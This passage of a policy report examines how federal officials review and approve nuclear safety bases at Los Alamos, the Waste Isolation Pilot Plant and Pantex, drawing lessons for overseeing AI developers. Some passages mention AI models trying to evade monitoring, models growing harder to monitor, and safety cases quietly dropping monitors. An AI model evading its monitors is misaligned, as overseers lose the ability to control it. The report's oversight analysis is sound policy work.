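The safety basis for the plutonium building at Los Alamos took about 22 months to go from draft to approval, roughly ten times the median for routine changes. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025), the contractor submitted a draft of the building's first analysis under the 2014 standard in April 2024. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) reported that officials approved the safety basis in February 2026.

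Finally, the department was reviewing its own work. The inspection office does not answer to the managers who approve safety bases, but it belongs to the same department and relied on forms that the field offices filled in. The field offices were to list no more than ten changes per safety analysis. The review's overall conclusion, that the process was "adequate and effective", therefore deserves less weight than its figures on timing, which come from the dates on documents.

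Even if mission need sets the pace, the reviews could still be careful. Officials with too few specialists have good reason to take urgent work first. But urgency may also limit how long they spend on each document. If easy and difficult documents take equally long because both must be ready when the work is due to start, the difficult ones may get too little scrutiny. The department's data cannot rule this out.

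### Refusals and forced changes

The near-perfect approval rate does not mean that officials accepted whatever they received. The inspectors' form had spaces for the date and reason of any rejection or withdrawal, but the published review does not report how many there were. Field offices quoted in the review found nearly all submittals approvable with only minor changes.

Federal staff raise many objections before a contractor formally submits anything. In an "in-process review", they comment on drafts while the contractor is still writing. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 15, 2016* (Verhaagen and Plaue, 2016) describes the first of a series of these reviews, which covered the treatment of hazardous nitrate-salt waste and was meant to give the contractor early feedback. If officials force a major correction at this stage and then approve the final version, the statistics show one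 approval and no refusal.

That practice is sensible, but it makes rubber-stamp approval hard to detect, because DOE-STD-1104 does not require officials to keep their in-process comments. An outsider who sees a clean document and a quick approval cannot tell whether the reviewers fixed the document or barely read it. An AGI program could avoid this by keeping the developer's first draft, the reviewers' comments and a record of what changed.

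Available records from Los Alamos show that federal officials sometimes refuse a contractor's safety documents. The Department of Energy's 2018 assessment examined a sample of 41 documents that the contractor had submitted over about four years. The field office required the contractor to resubmit 2 of 12 in 2015, 2 of 12 in 2016 and 3 of 12 in 2017. The rate did not fall, even though the contractor had been working since 2013 on a plan to improve its submittals.

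Officials also found serious faults in plans for new buildings. In 2013, 43 of their comments on a planned waste facility would each have prevented approval. In 2017, they made 55 such comments on a planned liquid-waste plant, although it was simpler and less hazardous. They objected, for example, that the contractor had not justified its claim that several kinds of chemical spill would do little harm. Comments pointing out contradictions within the documents rose from 14 to 35 percent of the total.

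The clearest technical error that federal reviewers caught concerned waste containers holding tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Workers had packed them improperly, and hydrogen and oxygen were building up inside under pressure. The contractor's safety argument relied on a badly wrong figure for the energy needed to ignite the gas. The reviewers pointed out that the true figure could be more than 100,000 times lower, so a far weaker spark might be enough. They also questioned whether the existing controls would keep lightning, wildfire or high winds from igniting it. Any release to the public would probably have been small.

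This review was also slow. The contractor submitted its evaluation in October 2016. The field office discussed these concerns with the contractor in weekly calls but did not put them in a formal letter until April 2017. The inspectors faulted the field office for not making the contractor assess the new information promptly.

The same type of container was at issue in July 2021, when federal officials in the field and at headquarters rejected outright a safety basis update from the contractor then in charge of the site's waste area. According to Gutowski, they told the contractor to add the safety analysis and hazard controls for venting the tritium containers. The new version also listed work that the contractor would not do until it had a modern safety basis, such as retrieving waste drums from trenches. The venting controls seem to have existed already in separate documents, but the rejection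 required the contractor to put them in the site's main safety basis.

That September, officials sent back the contractor's evaluation of a water overflow in the plutonium building. They gave the contractor about a week to fix six points. For one of them, the contractor had to consider whether water could enter each system that vents into part of the building's ventilation.

These cases show that federal reviewers can find real errors and refuse documents because of them, but not that every field office does so or that reviewers find most of the errors. The assessment rated the Los Alamos reviews adequate, but the field office was not working alone then. Headquarters officials and other federal experts contributed comments, and headquarters had to agree to each approval because it had found the office's safety basis work below expectations.

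An approved safety basis for radioactive waste facilities in Nevada also contained errors. *Safety Basis for the Radioactive Waste Facilities at NNSS*, a staff review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, describes faults in the hazard and accident analyses that had existed for at least five years and could have left the facilities with the wrong set of controls. In a reply to the Board, the Department of Energy listed "deficiencies in safety basis submittals and federal reviews" among the problems the Board's staff had identified.

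### Finding enough qualified reviewers

Most field offices told the 2023 inspectors that they had too few people for safety basis work, and many were struggling to fill vacancies. A new hire takes about 18 months to qualify as a nuclear safety specialist. Filling the gaps with contractors is harder at Pantex than at other sites, because security rules prevent remote work. The companies that run the facilities are short of analysts too. One was so understaffed that, with the field office's agreement, it had stopped preparing annual updates for some facilities where little had changed.

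The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Specialist Functional Area Qualification Standard* (2026) sets out what candidates must do in the 18 months. They must work out an accident's release and dose, with and without controls. They must also review a hazard analysis, an accident analysis and a set of technical safety requirements, justify any significant objection, judge the contractor's replies and write the reasons for approval. Candidates should preferably have a degree in engineering, physics or another science, or else experience in nuclear safety.

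This tests whether a person can do the job, not only whether they know the rules. But a candidate needs to perform each task successfully only once, and can do some tasks on practice material. Training courses use a virtual nuclear facility with its own safety documents. A specialist may therefore qualify without ever having told a real contractor to delay a project.

Under DOE-STD-1104, the field office manager who signs the approval must qualify as a senior technical safety manager and complete a one-week course in nuclear leadership. That training may be enough to weigh a good team's advice, but a manager without such a team would struggle to spot an error like the one in the tritium evaluation.

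The government has no established qualification for AI evaluators equivalent to the nuclear specialist's, so even a count of federal evaluators would be hard to interpret. An official who can run a hacking test well may not be able to judge whether a developer's monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it. A comparable AI qualification would require candidates to find the flaws in a sample safety case, build an attack on a proposed safeguard, and defend their objections to the developer's engineers.

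Pay makes it harder to recruit reviewers for AI than for nuclear work. In 2025, the General Schedule, which covers most white-collar federal employees, capped salaries at $195,200 a year, while leading AI companies advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus stock. Congress can authorize higher pay for particular jobs, and an agency can hire outside evaluators. But both federal employees and outside evaluators may be reluctant to block a developer's product if they hope to work for that developer later.

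An AI specialist's knowledge would also go out of date sooner. The methods for calculating a plutonium release change little during a reviewer's training, but the UK AI Security Institute found that models became markedly harder to monitor within a year. An evaluator who trained for 18 months would qualify on models that developers had already replaced. A government program would have to start hiring well before its first approval and retest its evaluators on each new generation of models.

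## What federal approval missed at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and accepted at Los Alamos

Federal approval failed in different ways at two nuclear facilities in New Mexico. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste, reviewers did not notice that the contractor had dropped one of the worst accidents from its safety analysis. At the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility, officials approved the safety basis even though they knew that the calculated dose from one accident was more than a hundred times the 25 rem evaluation guideline.

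### How an accident dropped out of the analysis

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, near Carlsbad, is a mine in a thick salt bed more than 2,000 feet underground. The Department of Energy uses it to bury waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, most of it from cleaning up weapons sites. Workers stack drums in a group of rooms called a panel and close the panel off when it is full. Until 2014, fans normally released air from the mine unfiltered at the surface. If a monitor detected radioactivity, the system would send the air through two stages of fine filters instead.

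The Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), by investigators the department appointed after an accident there, traces the history of the plant's safety basis. In 2005, the contractor classed the underground ventilation as safety significant because it carried air away from workers handling waste. The filters had no safety class even then. In September 2008, the contractor merged two older analyses and moved the ventilation to the lowest class, "balance of plant", so the safety basis no longer relied on it to protect workers in an accident.

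The contractor argued that it could prevent the largest release, a roof fall in a panel still receiving waste, which could crush drums and give high doses to workers 100 meters away. To prevent this, it relied on weekly inspections of the mine's roof and walls, which it made a binding requirement. It reasoned that only smaller releases were left to plan for, so the filters did not need a safety class. Federal officials accepted this argument.

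Over the next five years, the contractor removed first the inspection requirement and then the accident itself, with federal approval each time:

| Approved | Revision | Roof fall in a panel still receiving waste | Weekly inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0 | Expected more than once in a hundred years | Binding |
| 2009 | 1 | No change | Binding |
| January 2011 | 2 | No change | Binding |
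| May 2011 | 3 | Rated less likely | Assumed, but not binding |
| August 2013 | 4 | Missing | Not binding |

In Revision 3, the contractor lowered the accident's estimated frequency before counting any controls by assuming that its roof-safety work would continue. The department's method does not allow this, and the technical safety requirements no longer protected the assumption.

In Revision 4, the contractor replaced the accident in its safety analysis with a roof fall in a closed panel, which it expected to do little harm to anyone. Its supporting hazard report still listed a fall in an open panel. After the 2014 accident, the contractor admitted it had left the open-panel fall out of the analysis by mistake.

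The contractor had removed 15 of the 22 design basis accidents, including the roof fall. Design basis accidents are the ones that analysts calculate in detail. The investigators found no justification for the removals. None of the remaining seven accidents applied to the mine when nobody was working in it.

Revision 4 also assumed that every underground release would last two hours. This and other new inputs lowered the calculated dose to workers 100 meters away by a factor of about 2.6. The investigators objected that explosions and spills release material at once, and that the relevant fires would generally last no more than 20 to 30 minutes.

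### Why federal reviewers did not notice

Headquarters approved the repository's safety basis until late 2009, when it delegated that power to the manager of the Carlsbad field office. The investigators found that the analysis became less cautious from then on. The timing does not prove that delegation caused the change, but the field office was poorly equipped for the job.

The lead reviewer for the safety basis was qualified, but also ran oversight of radiation protection, which took priority. An experienced employee of a support contractor helped with reviews. The manager also relied on a senior technical adviser, who signed each approval alongside the manager and the leader of the review team. The first adviser held the post from its creation in 2007 until retiring in 2010, and the replacement was not qualified in nuclear safety. From 2011 the manager chose an adviser from the senior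 staff for each major change. None of these advisers was qualified in nuclear safety either, but they still signed the approvals.

The field office's safety evaluation reports followed the recommended format. They summarized the main changes and recorded the field office's agreement, but not its technical reasons for agreeing. When investigators asked for the reviewers' comments, the official files contained only a small share of the forms for Revision 4 and no review packages for Revisions 2 and 3. Unofficial copies kept by the lead reviewer showed that the field office had challenged some of the major changes, but not why it had found the contractor's answers convincing.

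Revision 4 took more than a year to approve because the contractor submitted it several times, so haste does not explain the failure. Reviewers had time to compare its list of accidents with the previous list, which would have exposed the deletions without any new calculation.

Headquarters also missed a chance to question the ventilation's classification. In late 2009, a headquarters team confirmed that the underground ventilation was correctly classed as safety significant. But the team relied on the older safety analysis, and the contractor was already putting into effect a new one that lowered the class.

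### The release of February 14, 2014

At 11:14 on a Friday night, an air monitor in the panel then receiving waste detected radioactivity. Nobody was underground, and 11 people were working on the surface. The ventilation switched to its filters automatically, but an operator who happened to be nearby had to open a fan damper by hand to get air flowing through them. Less than half an hour later, control room staff disabled the monitor, the only one working underground, because it seemed to be malfunctioning. Since it had the lowest safety class, staff could take it out of service without asking the department or the contractor's nuclear safety group.

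The next morning, technicians found radioactive material on samples taken downstream of the filters. At 9:34, more than ten hours after the alarm, managers told everyone on site to shelter. By late March, 21 people had tested positive for small amounts of radioactive material in their bodies. Monitoring stations detected traces off-site, at levels the investigators considered well below a public hazard.

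The material had escaped through two dampers meant to seal off the unfiltered route to the surface. Each of the two filter stages let through less than 0.05 percent of the particles reaching it, so the expected leak path factor, the fraction of airborne material that reaches the outside air, was 0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025. From samples taken before and after the filters, the investigators estimated that about 0.1 curie became airborne underground and 0.0005 curie reached the outside air. Those estimates give a leak path factor of 0.005, which is 20,000 times the expected value.

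Anyone who looked up the dampers' specifications could have foreseen a leak of about this size. Their design allowed up to 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute to leak past them, or about 1.7 percent of the roughly 60,000 that the fan drew through the filters. The investigators inferred a leak of 0.5 percent. Neither the contractor nor the department had identified the problem in any revision of the safety basis.

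Because the dampers had no safety class, they did not have to meet the nuclear industry's ventilation code. The contractor could have redesigned the system without them when it installed larger fans for mining, but changes to unclassified equipment got less scrutiny. Three weeks after the release, workers sealed the dampers with foam.

The investigators could not enter the mine before they published this first report, and they suspected that a roof fall or a loose roof bolt had broken a container. The department's second report, in April 2015, found instead that a chemical reaction inside a drum from Los Alamos had burst it. Workers there had mixed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter to absorb liquid, and the mixture had reacted and overheated. The repository did not start burying waste again until January 2017.

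The accident that happened was therefore not the missing roof fall. The roof fall had dropped out of the safety basis only six months earlier, so a better review of Revision 4 would probably have come too late to get the dampers replaced in time. Much earlier, while the roof fall was still in the analysis, officials had made the decisions that left the filters and dampers without a safety class. The 15 deleted accidents are strong evidence that federal review was weak, but weaker evidence that the deletions caused the release.

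The investigators also thought the safety analysis probably still bounded the release, because the contractor had considered accidents that would put more material into the air. But the analysis was also meant to identify the equipment that had to work, and it failed to do so. The investigators concluded that a careful hazard analysis, together with a well-maintained filter system, could have prevented the unfiltered release. Yet the contractor had violated none of the technical safety requirements relevant to the event, which showed only that it had followed the limits officials had approved.

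### The repository after the accident

The department upgraded the repository's safety analysis in 2016. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviewed the new analysis in *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Documented Safety Analysis Review* (2020) and found it adequate with four exceptions. One exception again concerned roof falls. The analysis covered smaller falls but not one running the full length of a room, although falls of that size had already happened in the mine.

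Another exception concerned barriers separating suspect waste containers from the rest. In 2019, the contractor asked to remove the barriers from its list of required design features because nobody could inspect them once waste blocked the way. This time the field office noticed the change and wrote that the barriers "should be graded as safety significant" because they prevented serious harm to workers. It still approved their removal from the list, along with a requirement to monitor the air in the same areas.

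The Safety Board's staff also found that the analysis did not calculate what would happen if incompatible waste reacted in a drum, the kind of accident that had closed the repository. The contractor assumed the rules for accepting waste would keep such drums out. The department had improved those rules since 2014, but they still depended on people at other sites knowing exactly what was in each container.

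The field office still had vacancies in its safety division and relied on headquarters for some reviews. After discovering a new hazard in 2019, the contractor introduced temporary controls, which it later canceled without the field office's knowledge.

### The approval at Los Alamos in December 2008

The Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos makes pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and is the department's only plant able to process large amounts of plutonium in many forms. In 2008 it was still operating under a safety analysis from 1996, though its contractors and the field office had spent six years preparing a new one.

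The new analysis contained 20 accidents that could approach or exceed the guideline of 25 rem at the site boundary if the controls failed. With the controls working, 19 of them fell below the guideline. The exception was an earthquake followed by a fire across the whole first floor. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2009-2, Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* (2009) reports that the dose from this accident was more than 100 times the guideline even after the contractor took its controls into account.

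The field office approved the analysis in December 2008. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2009-2* (2010) explains why. Officials expected an earthquake that large less than once in a thousand years. They believed controls on flammable material and ignition sources made a floor-wide fire extremely unlikely even after such an earthquake. They judged that starting a broad set of improvements was worth more than withholding approval over one scenario.

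This was a reasonable argument against refusing outright, because the plant was already operating and would have kept running under the 1996 analysis, without the new improvements. But officials could have approved the new analysis with a much lower limit on plutonium until the upgrades were in place. Instead, they relied partly on equipment that did not yet exist.

As a condition of approval, the contractor had to strengthen the stands under selected gloveboxes within three years, so that an earthquake would not topple the gloveboxes and start a fire. The contractor and the field office later decided this schedule was impossible. In 2015, workers finished strengthening the stands for gloveboxes that hold molten plutonium.

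The Safety Board argued that the stands would not have solved the problem even if they had been ready. Furnaces and other hot equipment could still tip over inside an upright glovebox, and fires could start elsewhere in the room. The contractor could properly count only the building as protection against this accident. The Board wanted immediate limits on exposed plutonium and a long-term plan, perhaps including ventilation that would keep working after an earthquake.

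The approval also made it easier to refuse further improvements. In June 2009, the head of the weapons agency turned down some ventilation upgrades because the newly approved safety basis did not require them.

### From about 2,800 rem to 189

Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation in February 2010. Officials knew about the high dose when they approved the analysis, and Chu wrote in the Department of Energy's *Letter From Secretary of Energy Accepting Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2010) that they had also recognized "weaknesses in the facility's control set."

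By then the contractor had submitted a new calculation with a dose of 189 rem, about one-fifteenth of the 2008 figure, which must therefore have been about 2,800 rem, or 113 times the guideline. The 2008 calculation assumed the equivalent of 5 metric tons of molten plutonium, nearly a hundred times more than the plant could melt at once. The new calculation divided the plutonium among six forms, and stricter limits on the amount of each form supported it.

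The contractor had also removed more than 11 tons of flammable material from the building and put some of the most hazardous plutonium into stronger containers. But most of the fifteenfold reduction came from replacing the unrealistic inventory used in the analysis. The earlier figure was alarming partly because the analysis was crude, so improving the analysis was a legitimate way to lower it.

The result was still almost eight times the guideline. Work with molten plutonium, solutions and finely milled powder involved 11 percent of the plutonium but accounted for 85 percent of the dose. The department acknowledged that stopping this work would bring the dose close to 25 rem. It decided to continue the work, citing the plant's national security mission, the low chance of the accident and further improvements planned for 2010.

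### The retreat from safety-class ventilation

The department's 2010 plan included ventilation that would survive a major earthquake. Its fans would keep the pressure inside the building low, so air would not leak out around the filters. The contractor was to finish designing options by March 2011.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board recounts the later history in the staff review it sent to the Energy Secretary in October 2025. In 2016, the department split the ventilation project into smaller ones that it would pay for from operating funds. The Board closed its recommendation in 2017, after the department strengthened the building. The department repeated its commitment to the ventilation strategy in 2020, but in March 2022 it dropped the goal of giving the system the highest safety class, because that "would require substantial facility upgrades" far beyond those it had planned.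 It would replace old parts as needed, but the safety analysis would rely on the building to contain the plutonium. Congress had meanwhile told the department to make more pits, with much of the work at this plant.

The contractor's April 2024 draft of a new safety analysis also relied on the sprinklers, which workers had upgraded and tested to survive a major earthquake. By cooling a fire, the sprinklers would reduce the force that pushes smoke and plutonium out of the building. The draft credited the sprinklers and other controls with cutting the dose from 257 rem to about 7 rem.

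The 2009 calculation assumed that the building would hold back 40 percent of the airborne plutonium. From this, and the published doses, it is possible to work out roughly how the analysis changed:

| Analysis | Dose without controls | Share of dose remaining with controls | Dose with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, approved | About 4,700 rem | 60% | About 2,800 rem |
| 2009 update | About 315 rem | 60% | 189 rem |
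| 2024 draft | 257 rem | About 3% | About 7 rem |

Between 2008 and 2009, the calculation changed mainly in how much plutonium the accident could release. After 2009, that amount changed relatively little, and almost all the improvement came from how much the controls were expected to hold back. The contractor could check the inventory by weighing containers, but it could not test how much plutonium would escape the building in a fire after an earthquake.

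The margin is also fairly small. The guideline is about 3.6 times the calculated dose (25 ÷ 7). The contractor used several computer models in sequence to simulate the fire, the movement of air through the building and the plume outside. If three steps each gave a result about a third too low, the true dose would be about 3.4 times the calculated one (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), almost enough to exceed the guideline.

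By comparison, a sand filter like the one at Savannah River would reduce a dose of 257 rem to about 0.3 rem. That estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 90 for the dose to exceed the guideline. The filter works only if the fans and ducts survive the earthquake, and the department gave up on the expensive work of ensuring that they would.

### The Safety Board's criticism in October 2025

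The Safety Board objected in a letter to the Energy Secretary that the draft depended on assumptions that nobody could technically verify and were sometimes not cautious enough. Its staff had not seen the nuclear industry credit sprinklers this way before.

The contractor had based each main leakage estimate on a single arrangement of the building after the earthquake, with particular doors open and particular walls standing. But the inner walls were not built to survive a major earthquake, and people would open doors as they escaped. The staff could imagine many arrangements that would leak more. When they suggested some, the contractor ran extra calculations and generally found that its original choice was more cautious. It also pointed to other safety margins, such as its assumption that plutonium would already be floating through the room when the fire started.

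The staff also doubted the fire model. Engineers usually assume that sprinklers like these stop a fire from growing, but the contractor assumed that they would rapidly shrink it. For that to happen, almost all the water's cooling power would have to reach the flames. The contractor replied that the system was designed for buildings with much more to burn.

Another weak assumption concerned the amount of fuel in each room. The contractor had surveyed the furniture, equipment and paper, but it had not proposed a technical safety requirement to limit them. The Board's staff had often found flammable trash where it was not allowed. The contractor said the sprinklers would still be effective if the largest cluster of flammable objects tripled in size. That may be true, but no binding limit would keep the cluster from growing further.

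Until workers finished a separate water supply, even the sprinklers depended on staff going outside after an earthquake to close valves by hand. The sprinklers shared pipes with other buildings, and an earthquake could break the branches to those buildings and drain the water away.

The staff nevertheless concluded that the overall strategy included adequate controls. The field office adopted almost half of the staff's comments for the contractor to answer. The dispute was mainly about whether the contractor had justified the confidence implied by a dose estimate of 7 rem.

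### Current status at Los Alamos

The field office attached conditions to its February 2026 approval of the new safety basis. Most of them concerned fire protection and related topics, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026*. The Board's staff had criticized this area, among others.

Most of the new controls will take longer to implement. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for April 24, the contractor planned to put the safety basis into effect in three phases over about a year, leaving new controls and other complicated changes until last.

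In the first phase, the new safety basis lowers the earthquake rating required for most gloveboxes and makes their checks less demanding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026) explains that the contractor wanted this change early because it was installing many new gloveboxes, partly for pit production. The requirements stay the same for gloveboxes that protect the public in the main accidents, so the early change may be harmless. Still, the contractor gains efficiency from the approval before it has added all the new protections.

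The field office also approved a new estimate of the site's earthquake hazard in early 2026, replacing one from 2009, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for May 22. The estimate determines how much shaking the building and sprinklers must withstand.

*Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Los Alamos plant had its fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023. Most of the plant's gloveboxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. A glovebox fire is much smaller than the earthquake fire in the safety analysis, but the analysis of each depends on workers controlling fuel and ignition sources every day.

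KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) reported outside research finding that an accident could kill more people than the government had estimated. The 25 rem guideline concerns the dose to one person at the boundary, not the number of people exposed, so it does not directly address how many could die.

### Unnoticed changes and accepted risks

The Pantex weapons plant in Texas had problems of both kinds. In Recommendation 2019-1, issued that February, the Safety Board found that parts of the safety basis for work on nuclear explosives did not meet the federal rule. For some accidents with very severe consequences, the contractor had not shown that its controls were adequate. The Board also criticized federal oversight and the process for keeping the safety basis up to date. The contractor and the field office had failed to fix some faults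 that were already known.

Better reviewers might have noticed that the roof fall had been deleted from the repository's safety basis. They might not have changed the 2008 decision at Los Alamos, where officials already knew the calculated dose. Sending a decision to a more senior official helps with a known risk but does little about a deletion that nobody has noticed.

The simplest protection against unnoticed changes is to make the contractor list every accident, control and assumption it has removed since the last approval, with a reason for each. Reviewers can then check the list against the old and new documents. An AI developer might revise its safety case for every new model, several times a year, and each revision could drop a dangerous-capability test or stop relying on a monitor. An official who read only the new version might think it was complete. Software could compare the two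 versions, but someone would still have to judge whether each reason was good enough.

The department now leaves decisions about known risks above the guideline to the head of the responsible headquarters program, which makes it clearer who accepted the risk. In March 2024, headquarters gave a special approval of this kind for large shipments to Los Alamos of heat-source plutonium, a form used in power sources. It expected stricter checks on flammable material in return.

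An official in an AGI program could face a similar choice if a developer wanted to use a model internally before its monitoring was good enough and promised a better monitor within six months. The approval should state the risk, restrict what the model can reach in the meantime, and expire if the new monitor is not working by the deadline. Without an expiry date, the developer could keep using the model and argue that its approved safety case does not require the better monitor, much as the weapons agency did with the ventilation at Los Alamos.

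## Starting up after approval, and approving later changes

After officials approve a safety basis, somebody has to check that the building matches it. Once the facility is running, the contractor has to work out which of its many changes need federal approval.

### The readiness review

In a readiness review, a team watches operators carry out procedures, questions them, runs drills and examines maintenance records. At the hypothetical plutonium building with an unfiltered dose of 60 rem, reviewers would check that the fans run, the filters have passed their tests, and operators know what to do when a fan stops.

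Until recently, new facilities went through this check twice. Under the Department of Energy's order *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), which covered all three hazard categories, a contractor team reviewed the facility first, and its members could not review work for which they were directly responsible. The contractor then certified that the facility was ready except for a "manageable list" of open problems. A federal team did its own review and also assessed the quality of the contractor's. Both teams separated the problems the contractor had to fix before startup from those that could wait.

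The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order signed on August 5, replaced the two reviews with one. Either the contractor or the department carries it out, depending on who authorizes the start:

| Activity | Who authorized it under the 2024 order | Who authorizes it under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new category 1 or 2 facility other than a reactor | Head of the headquarters program | Approval authority for the safety basis, or a designee |
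| Restarting after a federal official ordered a shutdown for safety reasons | Usually an official of similar rank to the one who ordered it | Approval authority, or a designee |
| Restarting a category 1 or 2 facility after a major modification ("substantial" in the 2024 order) | Head of the headquarters program, or a designee | Senior contractor official |
| Restarting a category 1 or 2 facility after a long shutdown | Head of the headquarters program, or a designee for category 2, after 12 months | Senior contractor official, after 24 months |
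| Starting a new category 3 facility | Head of the headquarters program, or a designee | Not covered |

The change matters most for major modifications. Federal officials must still approve the revised safety basis and agree to the contractor's plan for the readiness review. But the contractor's staff can now do the review, and its senior official can authorize the restart, so the order no longer requires a federal team to compare the finished work with the approved documents. Federal managers can still direct a particular restart themselves. A contractor must still follow the older requirements until the department changes its contract.

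A federal review normally takes three weeks: one for documents, one on site and one for the report. Reviewers who disagree with the conclusion can add a minority opinion.

An AI deployment needs a similar check, because a safety case can describe a monitor that nobody has switched on. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests, for example, the test machines were accidentally connected to the internet, and a reviewer would probably have found the connection by trying to open an outside website from them.

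### Six questions about a proposed change

Workers at a nuclear facility constantly replace parts, rewrite procedures and try new experiments. Federal officials could not study every change, so the contractor sorts them using a procedure the officials have approved. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) explains that this procedure determines only who may approve a change, because the contractor should already have established that the change is safe. A safe change can still need federal approval if it falls outside what officials considered when they approved the safety basis.

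Any change to the technical safety requirements goes straight to federal officials. The contractor can screen out minor changes, such as correcting editorial errors or replacing a light fitting with an identical one. Officials can also exempt whole categories in advance, such as changes confined to office areas. For the remaining changes, a trained analyst answers six questions, and a second person who did not help prepare the change checks the answers. If any answer is yes, the contractor needs federal approval.

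Suppose the contractor at the hypothetical plutonium building wants two changes, both adapted from examples in the department's guide. The first would replace a worn interlock, which cuts off the heat if the plutonium solution gets too hot, with a newer model of the same type. The second would reroute a drinking-water pipe above the electrical panel for the ventilation fans.

| Could the change... | New interlock | Rerouted pipe |
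|---|---|---|
| make an analyzed accident more likely? | No: it meets the same design standards | No: the pipe does not affect the heating equipment |
| make an analyzed accident more harmful? | No: the filters and plutonium limit stay the same | Yes: a fire could break the pipe, and the water could stop the fans |
| make important equipment more likely to fail? | No: it suits the same operating conditions | Yes: a leak could short-circuit the panel |
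| make such a failure more harmful? | No: it still fails with the heat off | No: losing the fans does the same harm whatever the cause |
| create a new type of accident? | No | No |
| create a new type of equipment failure? | No: it works in the same way | Yes: the analysis did not consider flooding there |

The contractor can install the interlock on its own authority. If the old interlock were mechanical and the new one digital, the answer to the last question might be yes, because software can fail in ways that a mechanical switch cannot.

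The pipe needs federal approval, even though it carries only drinking water and the safety analysis may never mention it. The contractor could avoid this by running the pipe along a different wall, but not by relying on a new safety-rated shield over the panel, because officials must also approve any new control that the safety analysis will credit.

Taken literally, the word "could" would cover almost any change, so the department asks analysts to look for a "discernible increase" in likelihood or harm. Most safety analyses sort accidents into broad classes, and a move to a higher class clearly counts. A smaller increase counts if it is obvious, for example when an interlock will face harsher conditions than it was designed for. Where the analysis gives a numerical dose or frequency, the analyst compares the change with that number.

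This approach avoids arguments over trivial effects but can let risk rise gradually. One class of likelihood runs from once in 10,000 years to once in 100 years. If 25 successive changes each made an accident 20 percent more likely, together they would make it about 95 times more likely (1.2^25), yet the accident could stay in the same class. Analysts might not notice, because they compare each new change with a safety basis that already includes the earlier ones.

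### When the analysis is found to be wrong

Sometimes someone discovers that the approved analysis is wrong, even though nobody has proposed a change. It may contain a calculation error, or list three pumps where the building has only two. The contractor must make the facility safe, notify the department and answer the six questions as if the building's actual condition were a proposed change. It must also send the department an evaluation of the situation before lifting any restrictions. The rule applies as soon as the analysis "potentially may not be bounding", so the contractor cannot wait for proof.

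The rule sets no deadline for declaring such a problem. The department's guidance allowed "hours or days but not weeks" to investigate. In 2020, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that some contractors had taken longer because they considered the information not yet mature. Others gave themselves a "grace period" to fix a problem without declaring it. During these delays, a facility could be operating outside its approved safety basis without the department's knowledge.

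Officials could take months to approve a permanent correction. Instead of stopping all work until then, the contractor can submit a justification for continued operation, in which it asks the department to approve a temporary change to the safety basis, usually with extra restrictions. Suppose engineers at the plutonium building find that the fans' backup power does not work. The contractor might propose lowering the plutonium limit from 10 kilograms to 4 until it repairs the system. The lower limit would keep even the unfiltered dose just below the evaluation guideline.

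Temporary arrangements can last a long time. The Safety Board found that some justifications had remained separate parts of the safety basis for several years. It also found technical safety requirements under which a contractor with a broken safety system only had to submit a recovery plan, and some of these plans had no completion date.

### The end of annual federal approval

Until November 18, 2020, Department of Energy rules required contractors to submit an updated safety analysis each year "for approval", unless nothing had changed. This gave federal officials a chance to consider all these changes together. Since then, contractors have only had to provide the current version. They also send an annual summary of their answers to the six questions, but it can leave out the changes they screened out or exempted.

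The amendment grew out of a 2017 memo in which Dan Brouillette, then the deputy energy secretary, called the annual schedule arbitrary and said it caused problems at complex facilities. A review there could take so long that the next update arrived before officials had finished the last one. The Department of Energy argued in the final rule that officials had already approved the important changes when contractors proposed them. It wanted officials to focus on those decisions and to reexamine a whole analysis when the risk justified it.

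The Safety Board objected that officials would find it harder to judge the cumulative effect of many changes, particularly in old buildings where equipment was wearing out. It asked the department to keep annual approval while it investigated why the reviews were going badly. It also wanted the rule to require reviewers to consider cumulative effects, and to explicitly require federal approval of justifications for continued operation. The department replied that the rule already covered these justifications, since contractors needed approval for any action involving an unreviewed safety question. It acknowledged that how the contractor sorted changes would matter more, but said this was intended.

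The same amendment removed another test, of whether a change reduced the "margin of safety". The department considered this test vague and said it had caught nothing that the other questions missed. Commenters pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had added new criteria when it made a similar change for reactors. The department declined to adopt those criteria but promised to consider guidance on cumulative change.

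Little has come of that promise. The six questions in the July 2022 guide still deal with one change at a time. The Department of Energy also said in 2020 that it would revise its standard for reviewing safety bases, but its August 2026 order on facility safety still relies on the 2016 edition. In February 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board listed a planned order on nuclear safety bases as not yet issued.

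It is hard to tell whether the amendment has made facilities less safe. Annual approval did not guarantee a careful review, as the roof fall that disappeared from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's analysis showed. But it required an official to look at the whole document every year, and the six questions do not replace that duty.

### Which AI changes a developer could approve alone

An AI developer may change a model every few weeks. The nuclear test suggests the following division of authority:

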